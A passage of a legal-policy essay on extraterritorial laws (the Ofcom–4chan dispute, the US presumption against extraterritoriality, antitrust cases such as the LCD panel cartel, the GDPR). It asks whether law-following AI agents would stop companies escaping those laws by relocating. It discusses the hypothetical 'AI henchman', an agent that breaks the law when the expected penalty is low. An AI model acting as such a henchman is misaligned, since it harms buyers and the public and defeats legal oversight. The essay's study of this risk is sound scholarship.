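# Extraterritorial laws and whether a law-following AI would stop principals escaping them by relocation

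## Jurisdiction, relocation and the argument to be tested

An extraterritorial law applies to conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Most laws apply only within that territory, so French speed limits do not bind a French driver in Germany. But some laws, many of them about business, bind people and companies abroad. The United States punishes some bribes that companies pay to officials in other countries, and the European Union regulates what some foreign companies do with the personal data of people in Europe. Every such law relies on a connecting factor, a fact that ties the foreign conduct to the state, such as where the conduct has its effects or who owns the company.

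Companies that dislike a law often respond by moving. A company may shift its headquarters, a factory, a bank account or a single deal to an escape jurisdiction, a country to which it moves so that the unwanted law no longer binds it. Sometimes the law does stop applying. In other cases it still applies, but the first country's courts and police cannot enforce it against the company, even when they know the company is breaking it.

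AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for somebody else, could change this. Some legal scholars want these agents to refuse illegal work even when the principal (the person, company or government the agent acts for) asks for it. A company can move out of a court's reach, but it would gain much less by moving if its agents refused to do the forbidden thing wherever it went. Whether this would work depends mostly on ordinary law about jurisdiction, so that comes first.

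### Law without enforcement

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience or collect a penalty. The American Law Institute uses this division in the fourth edition of its Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, according to an essay abstract on the institute's site, The ALI Adviser. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so its Restatements are not law, but US courts often consult them.

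The three powers have very different limits. To prescribe, a state needs one of a few recognised grounds. To adjudicate, it may need very little. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, defend the Restatement's claim that international custom imposes almost no limits on adjudication apart from immunities. The point is open to dispute, since they drafted those sections of the Restatement and were answering another law professor, Austen Parrish, who had asked whether it was remaking international law. Enforcement is the most limited power. A state cannot send its police or bailiffs into another country without that country's consent, so it has to find the offender or the offender's property at home, or ask foreign courts for help.

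A British dispute shows a state that has the first power but lacks the third. The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites to protect their users, especially children, from certain harmful content. Ofcom, the media regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global turnover, according to City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £520,000. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026) lists three parts: £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 for not properly assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how the site protects users from illegal content. Daily penalties of £500, £200 and £100 could follow if 4chan did not fix these faults.

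According to Biometric Update's *4chan won't play by UK age check rules*, Ofcom, which fined 4chan, says UK law applies to the site because people in the UK can use it. 4chan responds that it operates only in the United States and breaks no law there.

Ofcom could write to 4chan, consider the evidence and announce a penalty on its own, but collecting the money is harder. 4chan had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, and *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's observation that 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. Ofcom would therefore probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could seek the protection of American courts. The judge's remark did not decide the case, and Byrne is a highly partisan source. But he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee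 in October 2026 that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money.

4chan is not alone in leaving fines unpaid. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, cites a report from the political website Guido Fawkes that companies have paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom has issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the offending sites have blocked visitors from the UK, and three are operating as before.

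Those seven sites did two different things. A site that blocks British visitors has stopped doing what the Act regulates, though it may still be liable for past conduct. A site that keeps its British visitors and ignores the fine is still breaking British law, at least in Britain's view. Its conduct falls in the enforcement gap, which covers conduct that a law forbids but that the state cannot in practice punish because the offender or its assets are out of reach. An AI that refuses to break the law could make a difference only in the second case, because it would have no legal reason to refuse an owner's request to block British visitors.

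### Grounds for making law about foreign conduct

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists the accepted grounds for prescribing law. A state may regulate:

- conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory, and people and things present there;
- conduct abroad that has, or that someone intends to have, a substantial effect on its territory;
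- what its nationals do, at home or abroad;
- certain conduct abroad by foreigners against the security of the state or a few other state interests (counterfeiting its currency is the usual example).

The second ground is the basis of the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its own market. The third edition also covered conduct intended to have such effects, so a scheme aimed at the home market counted even if it failed. The fourth edition's text, reproduced in an open casebook on H2O, mentions only conduct that has a substantial effect.

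These grounds overlap, so two states can each have a valid one. Britain can point to the effect on British children, and the United States can point to an American company acting on American soil. The third edition adds that a state must not use its ground unreasonably where another state also has a connection. This reduces the conflict but does not resolve it.

### The American presumption

A ground of jurisdiction permits a state to make law for foreign conduct, but the legislature may not have done so, and statutes often don't specify whether they apply abroad. US courts therefore use the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. In *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court majority gave two reasons for the presumption. It avoids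 the friction that comes from applying US law in other countries, and Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates.

The test has two steps. A court first asks whether the provision gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. An express statement is not essential, though a provision rarely gives a clear indication without one. If it does apply abroad, it does so within any limits Congress set. If the court finds no such indication, it identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct Congress sought to regulate or the interests it sought to protect, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If it did, the claim can proceed even if other conduct occurred abroad.

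This test comes from three cases, and the differences between them matter to anyone thinking of moving. *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) was a securities fraud case in which the alleged deceit occurred in Florida but the shares were bought in Australia. The Court found no clear indication that the fraud provision applied abroad. It then held that the provision focuses on the transaction rather than the deceit, so the claim failed.

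In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court turned *Morrison*'s approach into the formal two-step test. The European Community had accused the cigarette maker of laundering drug money through cigarette purchases, and sued under RICO, the US racketeering statute. RICO incorporates a list of other crimes, some of which, including money laundering by US nationals, expressly apply abroad. All seven participating justices found this a sufficient indication that RICO's criminal provisions also apply abroad, exactly as far as the listed crimes do. They split four to three on private lawsuits, with the majority holding that a private plaintiff must show an injury in the United States.

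*Abitron* was a trademark case. Hetronic, an American company, makes radio remote controls for construction equipment. Foreign companies that had once distributed its products began selling their own versions under Hetronic's brand, mostly in Europe, with some direct sales into the United States. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for sales worldwide. The Supreme Court unanimously set the judgment aside but split five to four on why. The majority held that the trademark provisions cover only infringing use of the mark in American commerce. The other four justices would have asked whether customers were confused in the United States.

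Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026), whose author filed a brief for the minority's view, argues that the majority brought back a requirement of domestic conduct that *Morrison* had seemed to drop. Where Congress was worried about a harmful effect, the requirement can exclude cases that Congress wanted to cover. I think this accurately describes the result, whether or not the legal reasoning is sound.

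If a US statute does not clearly indicate that it applies abroad, a company can therefore move the forbidden conduct overseas and harm American customers without violating the statute.

Critics also complain that the second step is hard to predict. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* discusses the law professor Lea Brilmayer's point that step one requires Congress to be emphatic, while step two lets judges decide which domestic contacts count. In *Abitron*, all nine justices agreed on the outcome but disagreed about what had to happen in the United States for the statute to apply. An AI agent trying to work out whether an American statute covers a foreign deal will face the same uncertainty.

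### Five ways to move

Suppose that country A bans online betting, and a company there wants to keep its betting site running. It has five moves.

- It can reincorporate and become a company of country B. This works against a ban that binds A's own companies. It does nothing against a ban on taking bets from people in A, and managers who keep A's nationality remain within A's power to regulate its nationals.
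- It can move the act. Staff in B accept the bets and pay the winners, while the company remains a company of A. A ban on betting operations inside A no longer covers them, but a ban that binds A's companies wherever they operate still does.
- It can move the servers or the data. Things present on a state's territory are a ground for regulating them, so the location of a machine can matter. Often it matters little, because the same company is taking the same bets from the same customers through a computer somewhere else.
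- It can act through a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary. A separate company in B, or a contractor there, does the work, and on paper the one acting is a foreigner. The question is then whether A's law also binds the parent for what it ordered, paid for or knew about.
- It can leave the market by blocking customers in A, as the four British cases did. This usually ends the harm that the law was meant to prevent, and the company pays for it in lost customers.

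A company can escape a law by moving only if the move changes the fact that the law's reach depends on. Reincorporating is mostly paperwork, so a law that depends only on the place of incorporation is easy to escape. It is much harder for a company to change where its customers are or where the technology in its products came from. Legislators who expect companies to relocate therefore have good reason to base a law's reach on facts that are hard to change.

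### What a law-following AI is

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their principals, but only within the law. It considers agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as a human expert would. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines a law-following agent as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful orders. For example, an agent told to raise sales this quarter should not do so by bribing a buyer, even if nobody mentioned bribery.

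O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite of a law-following AI an AI henchman. A henchman may obey the law most of the time because getting caught would hurt its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. They compare it to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a prediction of what will happen to him. A law-following AI is meant to behave like someone who treats a legal rule as a reason to act, whether or not anyone is watching.

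Relocation separates an AI henchman from a law-following AI more sharply than almost anything else. Once a company and its assets are beyond the reach of enforcement, the expected penalty falls towards zero, and the henchman has no reason to refrain from breaking the law. A law-following AI should behave just as it did before the move.

Despite its name, O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal does not require an agent to obey every law perfectly. They think central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) matter much more than niche areas, and they leave open whether an agent may sometimes run a legal risk. Their case is strongest for agents that do government work, where officials' immunities make lawsuits a weak check, and for other high-stakes uses. They are unsure what to require of private companies, which are the principals that usually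 relocate. A ban on bribery would fall within the core they describe, but a rule about handling personal data might not.

They also say little about borders. They illustrate the danger of henchmen with two stories, one about extortion and one about a president who orders an assassination, and assume for simplicity that everything happens within US jurisdiction. Their research agenda has ten questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should reason when the law is unclear, but none is about which country's laws count.

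The Lawfare proceedings note that developers do not yet know how to build agents that reliably do what their principals intend, and making agents reliably obey the law is unlikely to be easier. The argument that follows assumes that developers succeed in building law-following agents.

### The argument

The claim that a law-following AI would stop a principal from escaping an extraterritorial law by relocating needs five premises.

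1. The law attaches to something that does not move when the principal does.
2. The AI counts that law as applicable to what the principal asks of it.
3. The AI knows the facts that make the law apply.
4. The AI refuses even if no penalty would follow.
5. The principal cannot simply replace the AI.

Conclusion: the route is closed.

Suppose A forbids anyone, anywhere, to take bets from people in A. The betting company moves to B and tells its agent to keep serving its old customers, who have not moved (premise 1). The agent accepts that A's ban binds it, although it now works for a B company on servers in B (premise 2). It can tell which customers are in A (premise 3). It refuses to take their bets although A cannot collect a fine in B (premise 4), and the company can find no other software or staff to take them (premise 5). If all five premises hold, the company cannot escape A's ban by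 moving.

The argument needs all five premises, and they can fail in different ways. If premise 1 is false, the conduct is legal after the move, and a law-following AI will help with it as readily as a good lawyer would. If premise 2 or 3 is false, the AI breaks A's law without recognising that it does so. Premise 4 looks safe because it is close to the definition of a law-following AI, but the permission to run some legal risk could weaken it, especially for a law that courts have rarely interpreted. Premise 5 depends on the market, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that some people will choose henchmen if they are for sale, because every legal constraint on an agent is a disadvantage to its principal. A country can ban henchmen, but a company might relocate to escape that ban too.

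The next four sections test premise 1 against US antitrust law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and US export controls on foreign-made goods. Later sections test the other four premises.

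## Antitrust law and effects on the home market

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids rival sellers from agreeing on prices or dividing customers among themselves. In the United States such an agreement is a crime under the Sherman Act of 1890, and its victims can also sue for three times their loss. A cartel, a group of sellers who fix prices together, can easily move its meetings to another country but not its buyers. Over the twentieth century, courts came to apply the law according to where the buyers were.

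### From the place of the act to the place of the harm

The Sherman Act covers trade "with foreign nations" but does not specify whether it governs what people do abroad. McIntyre's *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception* traces the question back to at least 1909, when the Supreme Court decided *American Banana v. United Fruit*. American Banana had bought a plantation in Panama. It claimed that its much larger rival, United Fruit, had persuaded Costa Rican soldiers to seize part of the plantation and stop work on the railway that would carry the fruit out. American Banana lost, even though both companies were American. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion that the law of the country where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful, which meant that a cartel could escape American law by meeting in a foreign city such as Toronto.

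The rule lasted, with exceptions, until the *Alcoa* case of 1945. A federal appeals court in New York gave the final decision because too many Supreme Court justices were disqualified for that court to hear the case. Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, had transferred most of its foreign business in 1928 to a new Canadian company, Aluminum Limited. Limited then joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a Swiss company that set production quotas, and from 1936 the members counted their exports to the United States against those quotas. Although foreign companies had made the agreement abroad, Judge Learned Hand held that it broke the Sherman Act, because the members intended to affect imports into the United States and had not shown that imports were unaffected. The decision began the effects doctrine in American antitrust law.

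In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court adopted the doctrine. Several American states accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of agreeing to refuse cover for certain American risks. The reinsurers had acted in London, where their conduct was legal. The Court let the case proceed by five votes to four, holding that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that has an intended and substantial effect in the United States. The majority saw no true conflict with British law because Britain permitted the conduct but did not require it. Justice Scalia, writing for the dissenters, thought the conduct's connection to the United States was too weak for Congress to have wanted the Act to apply.

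*Hartford Fire* is hard to reconcile with the presumption against extraterritoriality. The Sherman Act does not expressly state that it applies abroad, and the Supreme Court later told courts in *Morrison* not to guess what Congress would have wanted. The defendants in the panel cartel case described below asked the trial judge to instruct the jury on the *Hartford Fire* test, then argued after their conviction that *Morrison* had displaced it. The appeals court held that they had given up this argument by raising it so late, and did not decide whether it was right.

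### The 1982 Act, element by element

By 1982 American exporters were complaining that the effects doctrine made them cautious about cooperating even on sales abroad, where their foreign rivals cooperated freely. Congress responded with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act. Its one substantive provision (U.S. Code, 2011) is short and famously hard to read. It takes foreign trade, except imports, out of the Sherman Act, then puts some of it back if two conditions hold.

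If the cartel sells its goods into the United States, the 1982 Act does not apply to those sales, and a court uses the ordinary Sherman Act with the *Hartford Fire* test. Courts have not fully settled who has to do the importing under this exception for import trade. It clearly covers a foreign company that sells and ships to American customers, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that sells to a buyer abroad who then brings the goods in.

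For all other foreign trade, the conduct must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade inside the United States, on its import trade, or on the export business of someone in the United States. The export provision protects an American exporter that a cartel shuts out of a foreign market, but the exporter can sue only for harm to its business in the United States.

Each adjective does separate work:

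- *Direct* is the one that courts fight over. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the effect to follow as an immediate consequence of the conduct. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, has a looser standard. It asks for a reasonably close causal connection and excludes effects that are remote.
- *Substantial* has no figure attached to it. In practice a cartel in a widely used product meets it easily.
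- *Reasonably foreseeable* is an objective standard. A court considers what a sensible business person would have expected, so a cartel member cannot escape by saying that it never thought about American buyers. Whether an AI agent could make that judgment from the facts it has is a problem for premise 3.

The effect must also give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court explained this condition in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). In the 1990s the leading vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and buyers from countries including Ecuador and Australia sued them in Washington for what they had overpaid outside the United States. The cartel had also harmed American buyers, and the foreign buyers argued that the Americans' claim was enough because the condition refers only to "a claim". The Court assumed that the foreign harm was independent of the American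 harm, and it held that the domestic effect must give rise to the plaintiff's own claim.

The Court relied mainly on comity, the restraint that a court shows out of respect for another state's interests. It saw little justification for letting American law replace, for example, Japan's own decision about how to protect Japanese customers. The buyers reasonably replied that letting foreign buyers sue would protect Americans too. A worldwide cartel weighs its worldwide profit against its worldwide penalties, so if only Americans can collect triple damages, the cartel may still profit after paying them. The Court did not find this argument strong enough, partly because governments had told it that such lawsuits would discourage cartel members from confessing to the authorities in exchange for leniency.

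The buyers then made a second argument in the lower court. Because vitamins are cheap to ship, they said, traders would have bought them in the United States and resold them abroad if American prices had stayed low, and the foreign price would have collapsed. The cartel therefore had to raise American prices to keep prices high in Ecuador. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington accepted that this might be true but still ruled against the buyers, because the high American price could be necessary for their loss without being its direct cause.

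Under the 1982 Act, whether a cartel has broken American law is thus a separate question from whether a particular victim can sue for it. The panel cartel shows that a lot of money can depend on the difference.

### The liquid-crystal panels

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hsiung* (2014) concerned a cartel of six leading makers of liquid-crystal display panels, the flat screens in monitors, laptops and phones. From October 2001 to January 2006, the companies met regularly in Taiwan to agree on target prices, and they wrote a report after each of these "Crystal Meetings". AU Optronics, a Taiwanese company, passed the reports to its American subsidiary, whose staff used them to negotiate with Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Apple. The cartel's panel sales to the United States brought in over $600 million. The cartel ended when the FBI raided the subsidiary's office in Houston.

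After an eight-week trial, a jury in California convicted AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two of its senior executives. Each executive received three years in prison and a $200,000 fine, and the company was fined $500 million. The Sherman Act caps company fines at $100 million, but a general sentencing statute allows a fine of up to twice the gain from the crime. AU Optronics argued that only its own gain should count, but the court counted the whole cartel's. A cartel member within reach of American courts can therefore face a very large fine based on profits that mostly went to others.

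On appeal, the defendants argued that most of the panels had gone to buyers around the world, not directly into the United States. The Ninth Circuit held that enough had come in directly. Wolters Kluwer's *Convictions, $500 Million Fine Upheld in Price Fixing Case Against AU Optronics* reports trial testimony that AU Optronics was importing over a million price-fixed panels a month. Those sales were import trade, so the 1982 Act did not protect them. In its 2014 opinion, the court did not decide whether panels sold abroad and imported inside finished products would also have been enough, but it accepted that ground when it amended the opinion in 2015.

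Motorola, the American phone maker, sued for damages over panels that it and its foreign subsidiaries had bought from the same cartel. In *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation* (2015), Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, divided the purchases into three groups. Motorola itself bought about 1 per cent of the panels and received them in the United States. Its subsidiaries, mainly in China and Singapore, bought the other 99 per cent. They put 42 per cent of the total into phones that they sold to Motorola for resale in the United States, and 57 per cent into phones sold abroad.

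Motorola put the total at over $5 billion. Posner also gave an example with invented but roughly realistic prices. If the cartel raises the price of a panel from $10 to $12, the subsidiary's cost of making a phone rises from $100 to $102. The subsidiary then charges Motorola $122 instead of $120, and Motorola charges the customer $152 instead of $150. A 20 per cent rise in the price of the component therefore raises the price of the phone by 1.33 per cent.

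Under the same assumption, with a cartel price of $12 and a fair price of $10, one-sixth of every payment was an overcharge. Nobody proved this figure for the real panels, so the amounts below are only illustrative. They treat the total as exactly $5 billion.

| Panels | Share | Purchases | Overcharge at one-sixth | Can Motorola claim damages in the US? | Can the US government prosecute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
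| Motorola bought them in the US | 1% | $50 million | $8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiaries bought them abroad for phones sold in the US | 42% | $2.1 billion | $350 million | No | Yes, if the effect on US phone prices meets the Act's test |
| Subsidiaries bought them abroad for phones sold abroad | 57% | $2.85 billion | $475 million | No | No |

On these figures, Motorola could seek about $25 million, triple its damages of about $8 million. If all the purchases had counted, the claim would have been about $2.5 billion.

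The 1 per cent was clearly import trade, and the 57 per cent fell outside US antitrust law because neither the panels nor the phones ever came to the United States. The dispute was about the 42 per cent. Motorola first argued that these panels were imports, but the court said that Motorola, not the cartel, had imported them. The remaining question was whether the panels met the Act's two conditions.

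The Seventh Circuit assumed that Motorola met the first condition. The cartel knew that many of the panels would end up in American phones, and one manufacturing step between panel and phone did not make the effect remote. Motorola's case failed on the second condition because its subsidiaries had overpaid, in China and Singapore, and Motorola's own loss, if it had one, came from owning them. The court added that Motorola could not treat its subsidiaries as foreign companies when it paid tax and as part of itself when it wanted triple damages. By setting them up abroad, Motorola had accepted any weaker remedies under local law.

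American customers who bought the phones could not recover under federal law either. The Supreme Court's *Illinois Brick* decision of 1977 set a separate rule that generally allows only the first buyer from a cartel to sue for damages. The first buyers here were Chinese and Singaporean companies, so no one could claim federal damages for the 42 per cent.

The same conduct could still be a crime. The Justice Department had asked the court not to weaken its power to prosecute foreign cartels, and Posner wrote that the Act would not block a prosecution or an injunction if the cartel had the required effect on American phone prices. The government does not have to show that it overpaid for anything. Foreign governments also objected less to American prosecutors than to American plaintiffs, since prosecutors consult them first and private plaintiffs have no reason to. In June 2015 the U.S. Supreme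 Court declined to hear either Motorola's appeal or the criminal defendants'. In their petition, *Hsiung v. United States* (2015), the defendants had asked whether a seller that imports nothing itself can be engaged in import trade, a question the Court has still not answered.

The 42 per cent matter most for an AI agent. The Seventh Circuit read the first condition as determining whether there is a violation and the second as determining who can sue. If the effect on phone prices is direct and substantial, the cartel is breaking American law even though no buyer can recover damages. An AI henchman would notice that the largest financial risk had disappeared, but a law-following agent should refuse to negotiate the fixed price, just as it would if the buyer were in Chicago.

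### The European route

European Union law also forbids price-fixing agreements that affect trade between its member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates them and fines the companies. EU law does not impose prison sentences for price-fixing, though some member states have their own criminal penalties. The EU's Court of Justice extended this law to foreign cartels in stages, for a long time without adopting an effects doctrine.

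The EU Court of Justice first reached foreign companies through the single economic entity doctrine. EU competition law applies to "undertakings", and a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls normally count as one undertaking even though they are legally separate. In the *Dyestuffs* cases of 1972, the Court held the British chemical company ICI responsible for price increases that its subsidiaries had carried out inside the Community, which Britain had not yet joined. In *Motorola*, by contrast, the Seventh Circuit insisted on the legal separation between the parent and its subsidiaries.

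*Wood Pulp* (1988) concerned companies without European subsidiaries that could be held responsible. Producers from Finland, Sweden, Canada and the United States had allegedly agreed on the prices they would charge European paper makers. They argued that any agreement had been made outside the Community. The Court held that jurisdiction depends on where a cartel agreement is implemented, not where it is made, because companies could otherwise easily evade the law. Producers implement the agreement in Europe when they sell to customers there at the agreed price, whether through a branch, an agent or a direct contract. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's decision for lack of proof of collusion, but the jurisdiction ruling survived.

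Implementation is a narrower test than effect. It clearly covers sales to Europeans, but its reach is doubtful when buyer and seller are both elsewhere. The Court addressed such sales in *Intel v Commission* (2017). The American chip maker Intel had, among other things, paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer company that it supplied in China, to postpone or cancel laptops with chips made by Intel's rival AMD. The Court held that the Commission also has jurisdiction if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, which lawyers call the qualified effects test. Intel objected that few of those laptops would have reached Europe. The Court replied that the Commission could consider Intel's strategy against AMD as a whole, because otherwise a company could escape the Commission's jurisdiction by splitting one worldwide plan into many small parts.

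In February 2026 the Court applied this test to the airfreight cartel and settled much of what *Intel* had left open. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Airfreight cartel* (2026), airlines from several continents coordinated their fuel and security surcharges between December 1999 and February 2006 and refused to pay freight forwarders, the firms that arrange shipments, a commission on those surcharges. The Commission fined them about €790 million in 2010, lost in court because its reasoning was contradictory, and imposed new fines of €776 million in 2017. In 2026 the Court rejected twelve airlines' appeals and slightly reduced the fine for the Scandinavian airline SAS.

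The part that matters for relocation concerns freight from third countries, such as Japan, to the EU. According to Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*, the airlines pointed out that they had made almost all of these sales outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). They argued that the Commission therefore had to show both implementation and effects in Europe. The Court held that either test is enough on its own.

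The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains how it applied the three parts of the qualified effects test:

- A loss is foreseeable if the cartel members ought to have expected it from practical experience. Only a loss from a wholly extraordinary chain of events falls outside. The Commission did not have to trace how far forwarders had passed on the surcharges to shippers, or shippers to consumers.
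- An effect is immediate if the conduct is liable to have it. The airlines said that the effect depended on decisions by forwarders and shippers. The Court found that these decisions followed from the cartel through the normal working of the market, so they did not break the chain.
- On whether the effect was substantial, the Court rejected the complaint that the lower court had relied on features of the cartel that the Commission's decision did not mention.

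IndiaLaw's *Air Canada v Commission* describes how Air Canada wanted the Commission to assess the cartel's actual effects in Europe, which the Court did not require. The airlines also said that foreign governments had encouraged the coordination, but the Court answered that only compulsion is a defence.

A freight service sold in Tokyo to a Japanese forwarder resembles a panel sold in China to a Motorola subsidiary, because in both cases the first buyer is abroad and the extra cost is passed on in the price of imports. The EU can fine the airline, while the United States can prosecute the panel maker but does not let the buyer recover damages. The two systems are closer than their legal terms suggest, since *Motorola* was a private lawsuit and the airlines were challenging a public authority.

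The EU's own case against the panel makers went further in one respect. In 2010 the Commission fined several of them a total of €649 million. One of them, InnoLux, had sold some panels only within its own corporate group, to factories in Asia that built them into finished products for sale in Europe. In 2015 the Court allowed the Commission to count the value of those panels when calculating the fine, because the group was a single undertaking and had made the final sale in Europe. Under that ruling, a company cannot avoid EU competition law by moving the assembly of its own products to Asia.

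### Moves that fail and moves that work

A cartel that overcharges buyers at home does not escape antitrust law by meeting or reincorporating abroad. The Crystal Meetings took place in Taiwan and the aluminium quotas came from a company in Switzerland, but the law still applied. It also applied to Aluminum Limited, which was Canadian because Alcoa had separated off its foreign business, and to AU Optronics, which had never been American. Premise 1 is therefore true for such a cartel, because its members can change their nationality, meeting place and servers and the law will still cover the agreement as long as they sell to the same customers.

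A company can still escape by changing who gets hurt, and American law leaves it several ways to do so.

A cartel can confine the harm to foreign buyers. The clearest example is the 57 per cent of panels that went into phones that never came to the United States. The Ninth Circuit held that the 1982 Act is part of what the government or a plaintiff has to prove, not a limit on a court's power to hear the case, so conduct with no American effect does not break American antitrust law. A law-following agent that looked only at American law would have no reason to refuse. The conduct might well be illegal where the buyers are. China's price regulator, for instance, fined six panel makers 353 million yuan in 2013.

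A cartel that sells components to foreign manufacturers instead of finished goods to Americans avoids most damages claims but still risks prosecution. A buyer can partly undo this protection. The Seventh Circuit quotes the antitrust lawyer Robert Connolly's suggestion that an American parent could buy directly from the foreign supplier and keep its right to sue, though it would lose the advantages of buying through a subsidiary.

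Some countries explicitly permit export cartels. In the United States, the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts associations of exporters from the Sherman Act if they register with the Federal Trade Commission and do not restrain trade inside the country. Since 1982 American exporters have also been able to get a Commerce Department certificate that protects specified export conduct from prosecution and triple damages. Many other countries have similar exemptions or do not apply their law to cartels that harm only foreigners. But an exemption at home does not bind the importing country. Some of the American producers in *Wood Pulp* belonged to a registered export association, and the Court of Justice held that applying European law to them did not conflict with American law, which allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it.

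Whether an agent refuses to join a cartel could also depend on the form of the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues put central parts of criminal law at the core of what an AI agent must obey and are less sure about the rest. Price-fixing is a serious crime in the United States, but under EU law it leads to an administrative fine on the company. An agent built to obey only the criminal core could therefore refuse to join a cartel against American buyers but help with the same cartel against Europeans. The harm to the buyers would be identical, so criminal status would be a poor test of which antitrust laws an agent must obey.

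Moving pricing software to a foreign server should not change whether American or European antitrust law applies, because neither test depends on where a program runs. The harder question is whether companies using the same software have made an agreement. Two domestic cases bear on this question. In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies whose shared booking system had announced a cap on discounts. It held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message and did not object had taken part in a concerted practice. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

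Antitrust law does not forbid sellers to keep prices high by watching one another, as long as they don't agree to do so. Posner makes this point with an example in which phone makers might each match Motorola's higher price. Two pricing agents working for rival sellers might reach the same result. If they never agree, a law-following design gives neither agent a reason to stop, so their principals would not need to relocate.

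### Do cartels move towards weak enforcement?

Judge Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit that some foreign component makers are in countries that have no antitrust law or, more commonly, do not enforce it consistently, and that this doubtless makes the prices of many American imports somewhat higher. He cited no measurements to support this.

Measurement is difficult because researchers can only study cartels that have been caught, mostly through prosecutions in the United States and Europe. In a 2001 background paper for the World Bank, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow used such cases to identify industries in which authorities had found an international cartel during the 1990s. Developing countries imported $81.1 billion of goods from those industries in 1997, equal to 6.7 per cent of their imports and 1.2 per cent of their national income. These figures measure the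 countries' exposure to cartels, but they are not evidence that the cartels targeted them, and much of the trade may have been at competitive prices.

In a 2003 study of the vitamin cartel behind *Empagran*, Julian Clarke and Simon Evenett compared vitamin imports in countries that actively enforced cartel law with those in countries that did not. They found that buyers fared worse where there was no enforcement, which fits the idea that a cartel charges more where it is less likely to be punished. But the study covers only one cartel, and countries without enforcement differ from the others in many ways that could affect prices, such as the number of local suppliers.

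The most direct evidence comes from Scott Hammond, for years the senior official for criminal cases in the Justice Department's antitrust division. He said in several speeches that his staff had uncovered cartels that fixed prices in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but stayed out of the United States because their executives feared prison. He gave no count, and he had an obvious interest in showing that prison deters price-fixing. If he was right, these companies complied with American law by not overcharging American buyers, rather than moving offices or meetings to escape it. An AI agent that considered only American law would have had no reason to refuse to help them overcharge buyers elsewhere.

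## The GDPR and people located in the Union

A foreign cartel stays within American antitrust law as long as it overcharges buyers in America. Similarly, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often applies to a company because the people whose data it uses are in the Union, wherever the company and its computers are. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. Some also fall on the processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

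Article 3 applies the GDPR to companies with an establishment in the Union, and to companies without one if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how it interprets these tests in *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019). According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019), regulators apply the tests to each use of data, not to the company as a whole. A hotel chain in Thailand could fall under the GDPR for its marketing to Germans but not for its records on Thai staff.

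### An establishment in the Union

Article 3(1) covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these words broadly in two cases about the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

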